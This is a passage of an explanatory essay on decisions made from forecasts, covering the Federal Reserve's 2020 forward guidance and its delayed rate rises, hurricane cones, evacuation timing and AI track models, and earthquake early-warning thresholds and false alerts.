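Even if the alarm was false, it was only one case. Romer and Romer (2024), in *Did the Federal Reserve's 2020 Policy Framework Limit Its Response to Inflation?*, looked for earlier periods, back to 1967, when the Fed's staff expected unemployment to stay at least half a percentage point below normal. Inflation rose in every such period before 1990, and the one in the late 1990s ended in the dot-com bust. Only the years just before the pandemic passed without serious trouble. For the years before 1989, they had to use estimates of normal unemployment that the Fed made much later, and they concede that this may exaggerate the link between low unemployment and rising inflation.

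### The promise of September 2020

The FOMC adopted its new strategy in August 2020. A month later it applied the strategy through forward guidance, which means public statements by a central bank about its future interest rates. It said it expected to keep its rate between 0 and 0.25% until three conditions were all met at the same time.

| Condition | Kind of trigger | When it first held |
|---|---|---|
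| Employment has reached the level that the FOMC judges to be the maximum | Observed, with no stated number | March 2022 |
| Inflation has risen to 2% | Observed | March 2021 |
| Inflation is on track to exceed 2% moderately for some time | Forecast | By mid-2021 |

The employment condition had no number because the Fed considers maximum employment impossible to measure directly, so in practice the committee had to judge when the condition was met. Officials were also interpreting maximum employment more ambitiously than before. Jerome Powell, the Fed's chair, stressed the benefits of a strong labour market for people on low and moderate incomes, and he believed that such a market need not cause inflation. In September 2021 John Williams, president of the New York Fed, said demand for workers was very high but still thought maximum employment was a long way off.

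Few people thought the promise was reckless at the time. English and Sack, both former senior Fed officials, found no reaction to it in market expectations of interest rates. In a New York Fed survey, the banks and brokers it trades with saw a 14% chance that consumer price inflation would average more than 2.5% over the next five years, about the same as earlier in 2020. The median FOMC member expected the economy to reach full employment and 2% inflation at about the same time, roughly three years later.

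### The year of waiting

The economy reached the inflation goal first. Annual inflation on the Fed's preferred price index passed 2% in March 2021 and 5% by October. The Fed first raised its rate in March 2022, a year after inflation passed 2%, and inflation peaked at 7.1% that June.

A little of the delay came from the lag in published data. At the late April 2021 meeting, the latest annual inflation figure was still February's 1.6%. But it was 3.6% by the June meeting and 4.2% by the September meeting.

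To find out why the Fed waited, Romer and Romer read the FOMC's statements, minutes and twice-yearly reports, Powell's speeches, testimony and press conferences, and speeches by three other senior officials, all up to the end of 2022. They then examined whether each of four changes the Fed made in 2020 could have delayed a rate increase, given the reasons officials gave and the data they had at the time.

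Romer and Romer found that average inflation targeting did not explain the Fed's delay. Under this policy, the Fed would follow a period of low inflation with a period above 2%, so that inflation averaged 2%. Inflation had already averaged an annual rate of 3.8% between August 2020 and May 2021, and the FOMC expected it to stay above 2%, so the policy soon gave no reason to wait. The Fed had also said that it would respond to "shortfalls" of employment from its maximum, instead of "deviations" in either direction as before. This change made no difference either, because Romer and Romer found no FOMC member who thought that employment had risen noticeably above the maximum.

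The employment condition contributed most to the delay. In December 2021, with unemployment at 4.2%, the FOMC agreed that inflation had met its part of the guidance but decided to keep the rate near zero until employment reached its maximum, which several members thought it largely had. Romer and Romer conclude that reluctance to act early may have added to the delay, and the December meeting is their clearest evidence for this too. Most members thought employment could reach its maximum "relatively soon", which was sooner than a rate change could have much effect on the economy.

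Minutes and speeches record the reasons officials gave, which may differ from their actual reasons. For example, a member who expected inflation to fade did not want to raise rates in 2021 anyway, and could cite the guidance without feeling constrained by it.

Other economists blamed different parts of the strategy. According to Romer and Romer, *The Inflation Surge of the 2020s* by Gauti Eggertsson and Donald Kohn (2023) gave major roles to average inflation targeting and the emphasis on shortfalls. English and Sack report that Eggertsson and Kohn also criticised the guidance for making policy slow to change and for setting no limit on how high inflation could go before the Fed acted. The accounts overlap, since the Fed used the guidance to carry out its averaging policy. But in December 2021 officials agreed that inflation had been high enough for long enough, which suggests that averaging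 itself was not the obstacle.

English and Sack put most of the blame on the 2020 guidance's requirement that employment and inflation both reach their goals before the Fed raised its rate. If inflation surged while employment lagged, the Fed had to wait however high inflation went. In December 2012 the Fed had also promised to keep its rate near zero, but only while unemployment was above 6.5% and its inflation forecast for one to two years ahead was no higher than 2.5%, so either lower unemployment or a higher inflation forecast would have released it. Under the 2020 guidance, the Fed's rate ended up about eight percentage points below the one given by a standard formula based on inflation and unemployment, compared with one point when the 2012 conditions lapsed.

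The Fed had said that it would adjust its policy if risks emerged that could keep it from its goals, but it never invoked this escape clause. English and Sack suspect that it feared for its credibility. They also think it assumed it could make up for a slow start later.

### Whether forecasts would have done better

A simpler explanation for the delay is that the forecasts were wrong. Powell (2025), in *Monetary Policy and the Fed's Framework Review*, recalled that until the end of 2021 the Fed expected inflation to subside fairly quickly without a sharp increase in rates, as did most other central banks and private analysts. Romer and Romer have little doubt that this belief contributed to the delay. In June 2021 the median FOMC forecast put inflation at 3.4% that year and slightly over 2% in each of the next two. A central bank practising forecast targeting would have had little reason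 to raise its rate by much, because inflation was forecast to be almost on target at the horizon relevant to policy. The Bank of England did set policy by its forecasts, and it started raising rates only three months before the Fed.

The forecasts explain less of the delay towards the end of 2021. In September the FOMC expected unemployment to be 3.8% at the end of 2022 and 3.5% a year later, both below the 4% it had considered normal in March, and inflation to remain slightly above 2%. By December it expected unemployment to reach 3.5% by the end of 2022, and the great majority of members thought inflation was more likely to exceed their forecasts than to fall below them. These forecasts were far too low on inflation, but even they did not justify a rate of zero. Romer and Romer think the forecasts largely failed to justify it in September too, and arguably in June. On their reading, the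 guidance delayed the first rate increase by at least three months and perhaps as many as nine.

Inflation passed 2% in the spring of 2021, while nearly every forecaster expected it to fade. If the Fed had promised to wait only for inflation to reach 2%, it would have been free to act then, despite its own forecasts. The employment condition and the requirement that all conditions be met at the same time held it back. The episode therefore does not show that acting on forecasts works better than acting on observations.

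The 2012 thresholds would also have allowed the Fed to raise rates early. Unemployment had already fallen to 6% by the April 2021 meeting, below the old limit of 6.5%. The clause about forecast inflation would have helped much less, since the forecasts for 2022 and 2023 stayed close to 2%. But the thresholds only permitted an increase, and members who expected inflation to fade might well have decided against one.

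A trigger on observed inflation would also produce false alarms. In October 2020 Evans warned that annual inflation might pass 2% the following spring only because prices had dropped at the start of the pandemic. In August 2021 Powell argued that if a central bank responds to a temporary rise in inflation, most of the effect comes after the need has passed, and people lose jobs unnecessarily. Romer and Romer accept that acting early will sometimes be a mistake. But they argue that a bank that acts on current conditions will be wrong more often, because policy works with a lag, and that the remedy for bad forecasts is to improve them.

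The delay did less harm than some economists had feared. Once the Fed moved, it raised its rate by 5.25 percentage points in 16 months, and inflation fell a long way without the rise in unemployment that had accompanied earlier efforts to reduce it. Powell attributes this to the rate increases and the end of pandemic supply disruptions. The outcome supports Clarida's claim that the Fed could catch up if it started late, though luck helped. Catching up did not undo the price rises that households had already faced.

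### The 2025 revision and its first year

Powell announced the revised strategy on 22 August 2025. The Fed dropped its plan to make up for periods of low inflation and said it would take a balanced approach whenever its employment and inflation goals conflicted. It also removed the word "shortfalls", which Powell said the Fed had never meant as a commitment to "permanently forswear preemption". If a tight labour market or something else threatened price stability, he said, "preemptive action would likely be warranted".

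This was only a partial return to the policy of 2015. The new strategy still says that employment may exceed estimates of its maximum without necessarily endangering price stability. The Fed therefore still shares Clarida's doubts about those estimates, although it has dropped the rules it based on those doubts.

The 2025 review left forward guidance alone. Brookings' *The Fed does listen* points out that the review offered no lessons from the use of guidance during the pandemic. If Romer and Romer are right, this was a serious omission. Even in 2020, the Fed's formal strategy acknowledged that interest rates work with a lag and that policy must take account of the outlook. The FOMC tied its policy to observed employment a month later, in its forward guidance, and the 2025 text would not prevent it from making a similar promise again.

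Kevin Warsh, who succeeded Powell in May 2026, has avoided the problem by making no such promises. At his first meeting, in June, the FOMC removed its forward guidance and cut its statement from 341 words to 130, according to investingLive's *Warsh rewrites the Fed playbook as FOMC holds rates and signals hikes* (2026). He thinks policymakers used to spend so much time signalling future moves that they felt constrained when they had to decide, according to *Fed sẽ không bỏ phiếu về lãi suất tại cuộc họp tháng 10/2027* in the Vietnamese newspaper Báo Hà Tĩnh. That fits what Romer and Romer found in the December 2021 minutes, and they too had recommended using explicit guidance sparingly. The FOMC still publishes its members' forecasts, but Warsh does not contribute one. He finds it "not helpful in the conduct of policy", according to Global Finance's *Fed scraps forward guidance under Chair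 Kevin Warsh*.

In 2026 the FOMC's projection of inflation for the year rose from 2.7% in March to 3.6% in June. On 16 September the committee raised its rate by a quarter of a point, to between 3.75% and 4%. In *Transcript of Chairman Warsh's Press Conference Opening Statement*, Warsh (2026) explained that the committee must be confident that underlying inflation is moving towards 2% "clearly and at sufficient speed", and that it was not. This was a condition for leaving the rate alone, whereas the FOMC's conditions in 2020 were for raising it.

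The September increase was not preemptive, however, because inflation was already about 3.6% and had been above target for more than five years. So the Fed has yet to show whether it would again raise rates on a forecast alone. The Straits Times' *US Fed hikes rates, sees more tightening in search of 'timelier' drop in inflation* reports that the Fed does not expect inflation to return to 2% until 2029.

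In October the FOMC left its rate unchanged, and Warsh announced that it would hold seven scheduled votes on interest rates in 2027 and six in 2028, down from the usual eight. Two critics of the 2020 guidance now worry that the Fed says too little. English told the New York Times that communication matters more when decisions are further apart, as Kelty reports in *Silence by Trump's Fed chief risks rattling markets as ex-insiders sound the alarm*. Kohn argued that markets cannot adjust in advance to worries that the Fed never voices. The Bank of England's policy took effect early through mortgage rates. If American traders cannot tell what the Fed is worried about, less of its policy will take effect early, and it may have to make larger moves later.

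## Hurricane forecasts and evacuation orders

A hurricane's path, unlike inflation, does not depend on how people respond to the forecast, so forecasters can check each prediction against where the storm went. Central bankers act on their own forecasts, whereas the National Hurricane Center (NHC), a federal office in Miami, predicts the storm and leaves state and local officials to decide who has to evacuate.

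### Watches, warnings and the cone

Every six hours while a storm is active, the NHC forecasts its position and wind speed up to five days ahead. If the storm threatens land, the NHC issues a **watch** about 48 hours before it expects tropical-storm winds (63 km/h or more) or a dangerous storm surge (seawater that the wind drives ashore), and a **warning** about 36 hours before. It counts back from the arrival of those winds because drivers then have to get off the roads, as The Atlantic's *We’re Hitting the Limits of Hurricane Preparedness* (2021) explains. Until 2010 the lead times were 36 and 24 hours, and the NHC lengthened them as its forecasts improved.

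The best-known picture of a hurricane forecast is the **cone**, which widens along the predicted track. The National Hurricane Center (NHC) draws it by placing a circle around each predicted position of the storm's centre and enclosing the circles with a line. According to the NHC's update for 2026, each circle is just large enough to contain two-thirds of the errors that official forecasts made at that lead time over the previous five years. The table lists the circles' radii for the Atlantic alongside the average Atlantic errors from the *National Hurricane Center Forecast Verification Report* by Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026).

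| Hours ahead | Average error, 2020–24 (km) | Average error, 2025 (km) | Cone radius, 2026 (km) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 64 | 60 | 72 |
| 36 | 85 | 80 | 91 |
| 48 | 109 | 99 | 115 |
| 72 | 166 | 158 | 176 |
| 96 | 238 | 205 | 248 |
| 120 | 343 | 300 | 370 |

The centre should therefore fall outside any given circle about one time in three, and the storm can do damage far from its centre. The circles are also the same for every storm in a season, however predictable the storm is. PreventionWeb describes the two-thirds rule as a compromise between a cone that is too narrow and one that is too broad. In 2026 the NHC began testing a version that should contain the centre 90% of the time at each point. It uses ellipses, which account for errors in the storm's speed and direction separately, so the cone can cover more of the likely tracks without covering much more territory.

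The cone gives no probability for any particular town, so a mayor can't use it to apply the cost-loss rule. A mayor can instead use the NHC's wind-speed probabilities, which give the chance that each place will have winds of a given strength within five days. The NHC's surge map has a fixed threshold, showing the depth of water that each place has a 10% chance of exceeding, which the NHC regards as a reasonable worst case.

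### Clearance time

How early officials must order an evacuation depends on **clearance time**, the hours needed to evacuate a stretch of coast. Florida's Statewide Regional Evacuation Study Program's *Evacuation Study Summary Document* measures it from the evacuation order until the last vehicle has left the danger area or reached shelter. It includes the time people spend securing their homes, packing, driving and waiting in traffic. Clearance time also depends on who else is on the road, and Florida's planners include people passing through from other counties and people who leave without being told to.

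A county that can evacuate quickly can wait for a better forecast. The *Evacuation Route Study* (2022) from Hillsborough TPO, the transport planning body for the Tampa area, projects that residents would need 24 hours to evacuate for a Category 3 hurricane, the middle of the five-category scale. Officials there could wait for the 36-hour warning and still have 12 hours to spare.

New Orleans cannot wait that long. *Hurricane Preparedness*, a presentation by the city's emergency preparedness campaign, NOLA Ready, gives a timeline in which the mayor announces a mandatory evacuation 72 hours before tropical-storm winds reach the coast. Buses start collecting residents who need transport 54 hours before the winds arrive and stop at 30 hours, when the state opens every lane of the main highways to outbound traffic (contraflow).

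The storm's centre comes ashore within 12 hours of those first winds, according to New Orleans RTA's *Hurricane Preparedness*, so the mayor has to decide up to 84 hours before landfall. The average track error in 2025 was 158 km at 72 hours and 205 km at 96, which suggests about 180 km at 84. If the forecast track ran straight over the city, an average error to the west would put the centre near Lafayette, and one to the east would put it most of the way to Mobile, Alabama. In either case, New Orleans would probably escape the worst of the wind after more than a third of a million people had evacuated.

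If the mayor waited for the warning, landfall would be at most 48 hours away and the average forecast error would fall to about 99 km. But by then the buses should have been running for 18 hours, and they would have only six hours left to run. The storm may also arrive early. If it moves at 20 km/h and gets 100 km ahead of its forecast, the mayor has five fewer hours.

Hurricane Ida in 2021 left no time to follow the plan. It made landfall in Louisiana about 74 hours after it formed, so the deadline for the mayor's order, 72 hours before the first strong winds, had passed before the storm existed. The day after Ida formed, the mayor called for a voluntary evacuation and made it mandatory only outside the levees. The *After Action Report Hurricane Ida 2021* records that state and federal officials were consulted and that a mandatory evacuation of the whole metropolitan area was not feasible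 in the time left. Early forecasts correctly predicted landfall in Louisiana but expected a Category 2 storm, and Ida became a Category 4.

New Orleans now has fallback plans for storms like Ida. If time is short, the city helps medically vulnerable and elderly people leave first and may advise others to drive out or take shelter. If there is almost no time, it may open refuges and evacuate people after the storm. Contraflow has also become harder to use. Louisiana's plan requires several triggers to be met at least 72 hours before landfall, KFF Health News reports, and the president of neighbouring Jefferson Parish has ruled out contraflow, according to Axios' *Contraflow is dying as a New Orleans hurricane evacuation option* (2024). Since 2025 the NHC has been able to issue advisories up to 72 hours ahead for a disturbance that has not yet become a tropical storm. Previously it had to wait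 until a watch or warning was due.

### Clearing more coast than the storm will hit

Because the track is uncertain, officials have to warn a longer stretch of coast than the storm will hit. As a rough illustration, suppose a hurricane is heading straight for shore and its hurricane-force winds reach 50 km to either side of the centre, so they will hit 100 km of coast. To allow for two-thirds of past errors, officials add the radius of the cone at both ends. They would then warn 282 km of coast at 36 hours, or 2.8 km for each kilometre hit, and 452 km at 72 hours, or 4.5 km for each kilometre hit. The true ratios would be somewhat lower, because part of each error is in the storm's timing rather than its location.

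For a house on that coast, the correct alarm ratio is about 35% at 36 hours and 22% at 72 hours, even when the storm stays inside the cone, so most people who leave will find that they could have stayed. A later section discusses whether they leave the next time.

American officials have long quoted a cost of a million dollars per mile of coast evacuated, but this is only a rough guide, because a mile of beach houses is much cheaper to evacuate than a mile of Miami. Evacuations also cause disruption beyond the expense of fuel and hotel rooms. The National Academies recorded that nearly 2 million people left the Gulf Coast before Hurricane Gustav in 2008, including about 32,000 who needed help. The geographer Richard Campanella (2021) considers the order to evacuate New Orleans wise, because the levees were still weak after Hurricane Katrina, but he notes that it disrupted the city for weeks.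 A mandatory order brings government buses and often raises what insurers pay to residents who leave, so a mayor who issues only a voluntary order shifts some of the cost to households.

### Hurricane Rita

Hurricane Katrina struck on 29 August 2005, flooded most of New Orleans and killed more than a thousand people, many of whom had stayed behind. Three weeks later Hurricane Rita reached Category 5 in the Gulf of Mexico and appeared to be heading for the Texas coast near Houston. Officials ordered people to leave the areas at risk from storm surge, but far more people left than had been told to. ABC13's *Harris County storm evacuation zones and routes* describes millions of people, most from outside the evacuation zones, stuck for hours in stopped traffic on the highways.

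It was very hot, and many cars ran out of fuel. Near Dallas, a bus carrying nursing-home residents caught fire and 23 of them died. By most estimates, around 100 deaths were linked to the evacuation. Rita then turned and came ashore on 24 September near the border with Louisiana, more than 100 km east of Galveston. Campanella notes that more people died on the road than from wind, rain or surge.

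Many people left partly because they had just watched what happened to those who stayed during Katrina, and partly because a Category 5 hurricane heading for Houston would have frightened people in any year.

Rita was a false alarm for Houston, but the storm missed Galveston by less than today's average error for a three-day forecast. Officials who had to clear the coast three days ahead would face much the same choice now. The worse failure was that people who were safe at home also left, which planners call **shadow evacuation**. The cost-loss rule treats the cost of acting as fixed, but on a highway that cost rises with the number of people who leave. Each car from a safe suburb delayed people leaving the coast, and if Rita had hit Galveston, some of those people might still have been on the road when it arrived.

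The Houston region now divides its surge-prone areas into four zones by postal code, and officials stagger evacuation orders so that people nearest the water leave first. KPRC 2's *Hurricane evacuation routes* (2026) says the zones are meant to avoid emptying the whole region for every storm. The regional council tells residents to leave only if they live in a surge zone and officials have ordered them out, according to FOX 26 Houston's *Houston evacuation routes, zones by zip code for 2026 hurricane season*. Planners allow for some people ignoring this advice, and a study of south-east Texas by Texas A&M University (2025) assumes that 30% of people outside the zones will leave anyway.

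Staged orders also make better use of forecasts, because officials can clear the outermost zone while the track is still uncertain and decide about the next one after several more forecasts. A mayor can then respond in part, somewhat as a central bank can. Louisiana also stages its evacuations. Its last phase, which covers parts of New Orleans inside the levees, begins 30 hours before tropical-storm winds, according to Plaquemines Parish. But staging only works if people wait their turn, and many in Houston probably would not have waited after Katrina.

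### Better forecasts and the AI models

Cangialosi and colleagues report that over the past couple of decades the NHC's average track errors have fallen by about 75% for forecasts one to three days ahead, and by 60–70% for four and five days. Most of the improvement came from better physics-based models, which calculate how air, heat and moisture move. In 2025 the NHC also began using AI models, which learn from records of past weather how storms tend to develop.

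The best of the AI models, from Google DeepMind, beat the NHC's official forecast in its first Atlantic season at every lead time up to three days. Over the same 103 forecasts, its average three-day error was 123 km, against 151 km for the NHC and 190 km for the leading European physics model. At five days the NHC was slightly better. The Straits Times' *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* reports a DeepMind paper's finding that the model gives forecasters an extra day of accuracy on average. The 2025 results show a similar gain over the European model, whose two-day error was about the same as DeepMind's three-day error. The gain over the official forecast was only about nine hours. A mayor gets the smaller gain, because mayors would otherwise rely on the official forecast rather than a single physics model.

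In October 2026 the NHC relied on the DeepMind model for Hurricane Isaias. Three days before landfall, the main physics models predicted the storm would hit Louisiana or Mississippi, hundreds of kilometres too far west, according to Infobae's *El modelo de IA de Google acertó la ruta del huracán Isaias* (2026). DeepMind's model predicted a Florida landfall, and the NHC kept its own forecast close to the model's from the first advisory, as KSL's *Why the National Hurricane Center bet big on AI to forecast Isaias* describes. Isaias came ashore near Destin, Florida. A forecast based on the physics models could have alarmed New Orleans needlessly and given the Florida Panhandle less warning.

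Isaias proves little by itself because it was the only Atlantic hurricane of 2026, but *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) reports that by September the model had predicted tracks more accurately than the NHC across the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific. The model did badly on the track of Hurricane Simon in the Pacific, however, and the NHC's director told reporters that his forecasters had predicted the strength of Isaias 20–40% more accurately than the model did. Michael Lowry, a hurricane specialist who once advised the NHC, told KJZZ's *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (2026) that nobody knows why the models get a forecast right or wrong. Forecasters who can't see the reason for a prediction have to rely mostly on the model's past record, which may not include anything like the next unusual storm.

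Officials also need to know how strong a storm will be to decide which zones to clear, and a better track forecast does not provide that. In 2025 the official three-day forecast of wind speed was off by 29 km/h on average, about the width of one hurricane category and 45% more than in the previous five years. Many storms that year strengthened very quickly, as Ida had.

### Separate forecasters and public scores

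Because the NHC does not order evacuations, it has less reason to bias a forecast to justify an evacuation or save a city the expense of one. The separation also lets cities with different needs, such as Tampa and New Orleans, act on the same forecast a day or two apart. A central bank that judges its own policy by its own forecast has neither advantage. The separation is not complete, because issuing a warning already requires a judgement about how much risk deserves one, and mayors ask forecasters for advice, as New Orleans did before Ida. It can also lead to disputes over who is to blame when people die, which a later section discusses.

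The NHC also scores its forecasts in public every year. It measures the distance between each predicted position and the storm's actual position, which it establishes after the season. Raw errors can flatter forecasters in an easy year, so the NHC compares them with those of a simple statistical model that knows only the storm's recent movement and how past storms behaved:

skill = 100 × (error of simple model − error of forecast) / error of simple model

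In 2025, the simple model's three-day forecasts missed by 544 km and the NHC's by 158 km, a skill of 71%. According to the same report, a private company's model did better than the NHC over the first three days, and the NHC's two-day track error was 99 km, just above its official target of 96 km. The National Hurricane Center (2026) publishes the individual errors back to 1970, so anyone can check the figures.

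The NHC uses these scores to set the size of the cone, which shrank by 4–8% at most lead times in 2026. The scores also gave forecasters grounds for trusting a new kind of model within a year. Both uses depend on having many cases. Even in 2025, when the NHC issued fewer Atlantic forecasts than usual, it issued 240. Mandatory evacuations of a large city are much rarer, and the annual report does not cover them. A mayor can look up how far the average three-day forecast misses, but has no similar record of how often an evacuation order given three days ahead proved worthwhile.

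## Earthquake early warning

Because nobody can predict when an earthquake will start, earthquake early warning systems detect one that has already begun and forecast the shaking that will reach places farther away. People in the path of the seismic waves have seconds to act, compared with the days a mayor has to decide how to respond to a hurricane. Software therefore sends the alert before any scientist or official can check it.

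Early warning is possible because data travel faster than seismic waves. An earthquake sends out weak P waves, which move through the crust at about 6 km per second, and stronger S waves, which do most of the damage and move at about 3.5 km per second. The S waves take about 29 seconds to reach a city 100 km away. If an alert arrives 10 seconds after the earthquake starts, people there have about 19 seconds to get under a table. Anyone within 35 km gets no warning.

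### From first waves to alert

The US Geological Survey (USGS) runs the American system, ShakeAlert, with several universities. It covers California, Oregon and Washington. *ShakeAlert® Version 3, Expected Performance in Large Earthquakes* (McGuire, Ulberg and colleagues, 2025) describes how the version introduced in March 2024 works.

The software waits until at least four stations have picked up P waves. It calculates the earthquake's location from the waves' arrival times and estimates its magnitude from the first few seconds of movement. Equations fitted to past earthquakes convert the location and magnitude into expected shaking at each distance. If the estimates pass set thresholds, ShakeAlert sends a message to phone networks, apps and users such as railways. For a shallow earthquake in an area with many stations, this takes four to six seconds. The software keeps revising its estimates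 as the rupture grows.

Delivering the alert takes up to 5 more seconds for many users, and people need 5 to 15 seconds to drop to the floor and take cover.

Magnitude describes the whole earthquake, while intensity describes the shaking at one place. On the American intensity scale (MMI), 3 is weak shaking, 4 is light and 6 is strong. USGS's *Earthquake Early Warning on Your Cell Phone* (2026) gives the current thresholds for magnitude and intensity, and a phone receives an alert only if both are met.

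| Alert | Minimum estimated magnitude | Minimum predicted shaking (MMI) |
|---|---|---|
| Government wireless alert | 5.0 | 4 |
| iPhone | 4.5 | 4 |
| Android | 4.5 | 3 |
| MyShake app | 4.5 | 3 |

Japan's threshold for a public warning is higher. The Japan Meteorological Agency (JMA) issues one when it expects shaking of at least "lower 5" on the Japanese scale somewhere, and the warning covers every district where it expects 4 or more. Minson, Baltay and colleagues (2019), in *The Limits of Earthquake Early Warning Accuracy and Best Alerting Strategy*, equate shaking above 4 on that scale with about 6 to 7 on the American one. In 2023 the JMA added a criterion for the slow swaying that endangers people in tall buildings.

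### Why useful alerts come at weak predicted shaking

The American thresholds are well below the level at which people usually get hurt, which McGuire and colleagues put at about 5.5. They are low mainly because a large earthquake takes time to develop. A rupture starts at one point on a fault and spreads, and its first moments look the same whether it will stop after a second or run for hundreds of kilometres.

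Minson, Meier and colleagues (2018), in *The limits of earthquake early warning*, calculated how early a perfect system, with no delays, could forecast shaking of a given strength. Their formula for the duration of a rupture of magnitude *M* works out at roughly

*T* = 1.2 × 10^((*M* − 5)/2) seconds,

which gives about 1 second for magnitude 5, 12 for magnitude 7 and 37 for magnitude 8. They assumed, generously, that the system can recognise an earthquake's final size halfway through. The table applies this to three forecasts, with shaking as a percentage of *g*, the acceleration due to gravity. Light shaking begins at about 2% and strong shaking at about 10%.

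| Forecast | Magnitude needed | Earliest forecast | S waves arrive | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% of *g*, 25 km away | 5 | 0.5 s | 7 s | 6.5 s |
| 2% of *g*, 100 km away | 6.7 | 4 s | 29 s | 25 s |
| 10% of *g*, 65 km away | 8 | 18 s | 19 s | 1 s or less |

A warning system cannot forecast strong shaking at a site 65 km away until the rupture is growing toward magnitude 8, and by then the S waves have almost reached the site.

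Even the most favourable case leaves little time. Minson and colleagues modelled a magnitude 8 earthquake that begins off the coast of northern California and runs south along the San Andreas fault towards San Francisco. In the model, very strong shaking (20% of *g*) reaches the city about 75 seconds after the rupture starts.

| Alert San Francisco when predicted shaking reaches | Seconds after rupture begins | Seconds left before 20% of *g* |
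|---|---|---|
| 2% of *g* | 20 | 55 |
| 5% of *g* | 38 | 37 |
| 10% of *g* | 54 | 21 |
| 20% of *g* | 67 | 8 |

Someone who wants an alert only for very strong shaking gets eight seconds of warning, and perhaps three by the time the message reaches their phone. An alert at 2% gives almost a minute. But at that point the earthquake has only reached magnitude 7 and is more likely to stop than to grow to magnitude 8, so most people who want the longer warning will take cover for shaking that never becomes dangerous.

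The 2019 paper gives a second reason for low thresholds. Even if an earthquake's final size and location were available at once, the shaking at any one place would typically differ from the prediction by a factor of about two. Minson and colleagues simulated 10 million earthquakes across California for a user who suffers damage at shaking of 20% of *g*, and compared rules for when to act.

| Act when the chance of damaging shaking is at least | Predicted shaking at that point | Damaging earthquakes caught | Alerts that are false |
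|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 48.6% of *g* | 2% | 6% |
| 50% | 20% of *g* | 28% | 31% |
| 10% | 8.2% of *g* | 73% | 70% |

Sending an alert only when the predicted shaking reaches the damaging level (the 50% row) misses 72% of damaging earthquakes. Small earthquakes are so much more common than large ones that most damaging cases come from the few small ones that shake a place unexpectedly hard.

Which row is best depends on the user's cost-loss ratio, *C*/*L*. Their formula for the share of preventable loss that a user avoids amounts to

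hit rate × (1 − (*C*/*L*) ÷ correct alarm ratio).

Taking cover under a table takes little effort, so *C*/*L* might be 1/100. Waiting for a 50% chance then saves 28% of the preventable loss. Acting at a 5% chance saves 80%, even though 79% of the alerts are false. Another example in the paper is a printer who loses $200 by stopping the presses and $1,000 if they jam. If the presses jam when shaking reaches 20% of *g*, the printer saves about 24% by acting at a 10% chance and about 20% at 50%, but only about 4% at 5%, because the losses from stoppages offset nearly all the benefit. For a nuclear power station, where an emergency shutdown costs more than $250 million, the alerts may not be worth using.

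These calculations treat every false alert as equally harmful and leave out any loss of trust. McGuire and colleagues acknowledge that "alert fatigue" is not yet well understood for earthquake alerts, and a later section discusses surveys of how many false alerts people will tolerate. They also found that ShakeAlert could raise its minimum magnitude to about 5.5 without doing worse in large earthquakes, which pass that size within a few seconds. This would spare people many alerts for moderate earthquakes. Raising the shaking threshold would do more harm, because warning times drop sharply as the threshold rises from a predicted intensity of 4 to 5.

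### ShakeAlert's record

In *CEEWS*, Marty counts 106 true alerts, 3 false ones and 8 misses in California between October 2019 and August 2024. That is a correct alarm ratio of 97%, far above any in the simulations, but it measures something different, because an alert counts as true if there was an earthquake of about the reported size near the reported location, even if most people who received the alert felt nothing. The three false alerts were also for real earthquakes, which the system had located badly.

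Few of these earthquakes were large enough to test whether the warnings protect people. In the magnitude 7.1 Ridgecrest earthquake of July 2019, when Los Angeles was still testing public alerts, only 25–30% of the places where shaking reached intensity 6 could have received a usable warning, and none of those where it reached 7 or more. The software relied too heavily on the first few seconds of data, and some data arrived late. After an overhaul, places with intensity 8 shaking got up to 12 seconds of warning in the magnitude 6.4 Ferndale earthquake of 2022, though some got none. *Exploring end-to-end earthquake early warning performance in large earthquakes* ran the American software on recordings of the 2023 earthquakes in Türkiye. With alerts triggered at a predicted intensity of 3 or 4, places where shaking peaked at 6 to 8 would have had up to 20–30 seconds of warning.

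The overhaul also created a new source of false alarms. To recognise large earthquakes sooner, the software now gives more weight to the stations with the longest recordings, so one or two of the first four stations can largely determine the first magnitude estimate. In tests, that estimate tended to be too high. ShakeAlert therefore limits alerts to within 100 km of the earthquake for the first five seconds, then extends them to the full area. In May 2023, the first estimate for an earthquake near Prattville, California, was 6.4. Five seconds later, the estimate had fallen to 5.5, and the distance limit had prevented unnecessary wireless alerts in Sacramento.

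The pause does not catch every overestimate. On 24 June 2026, phones in Reno, Nevada, received alerts for a magnitude 5.6 earthquake some 290 km away, near Willits, California, because the first estimate was too high. More than a million people received an alert (CBS News, *Northern California 5.6 magnitude earthquake prompts ShakeAlerts for over 1 million people*). Christie Rowe, director of the Nevada Seismological Laboratory, said she would rather get an alert and feel nothing than miss one that mattered (Palma, 2026, *Unexpected earthquake alert reached Northern Nevadans*).

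### The Nevada earthquake that did not happen

At 8:07 a.m. on 4 December 2025, ShakeAlert reported a magnitude 5.9 earthquake about 23 km east of Carson City, Nevada. USGS's *Post-ShakeAlert® Message Summary* (2025), generated automatically five minutes later, predicted moderate shaking in Carson City within 7 seconds and light shaking in Reno within 12. People as far away as San Francisco received phone alerts telling them to take cover.

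There was no earthquake. ShakeAlert's chief scientist told FOX 5 DC that USGS staff, who are on watch around the clock, checked the data, recognised the error and deleted the event from the website (*USGS deletes 5.9 quake in Nevada from its website*, 2025). The alert had already gone out by then. *After False Earthquake Alert, Lawmakers Demand Answers on How It Was Sent* (Graff, 2025) reports that this was the first time ShakeAlert had warned of a nonexistent earthquake since public alerts began in 2019.

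USGS's *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (January 2026) traces the alert to five seismometers near the border between California and Nevada. Three gave false readings because of a fault in the communications between Reno and ShakeAlert's processing centres. The fourth was broken, and the fifth, in a town, had picked up local noise. The software's checks for such signals did not stop the alert. Rowe had earlier said that a faulty power system at one Nevada station played a part. A ShakeAlert scientist at Berkeley said that this station had disrupted the transmission of data, which would fit the communications fault that USGS described.

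ShakeAlert requires four stations because a passing lorry can easily cause a false reading at one, but four are very unlikely to give false readings at the same moment. That reasoning holds only if their errors are independent. Suppose each of four stations gives a false reading in one ten-second interval out of 1,000. If the faults are independent, all four give false readings together in one interval out of a trillion, or about once in 300,000 years. But suppose three of the stations share a link, and a fault in it makes all three give false readings once in 100,000 intervals. All four then give false readings together in one interval out of 100 million, or about once in 30 years. In a network with many such groups, this would happen somewhere much sooner.

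On 4 December the communications fault produced three of the four readings that the rule requires. There were also two unrelated errors, only one of which was needed to reach four.

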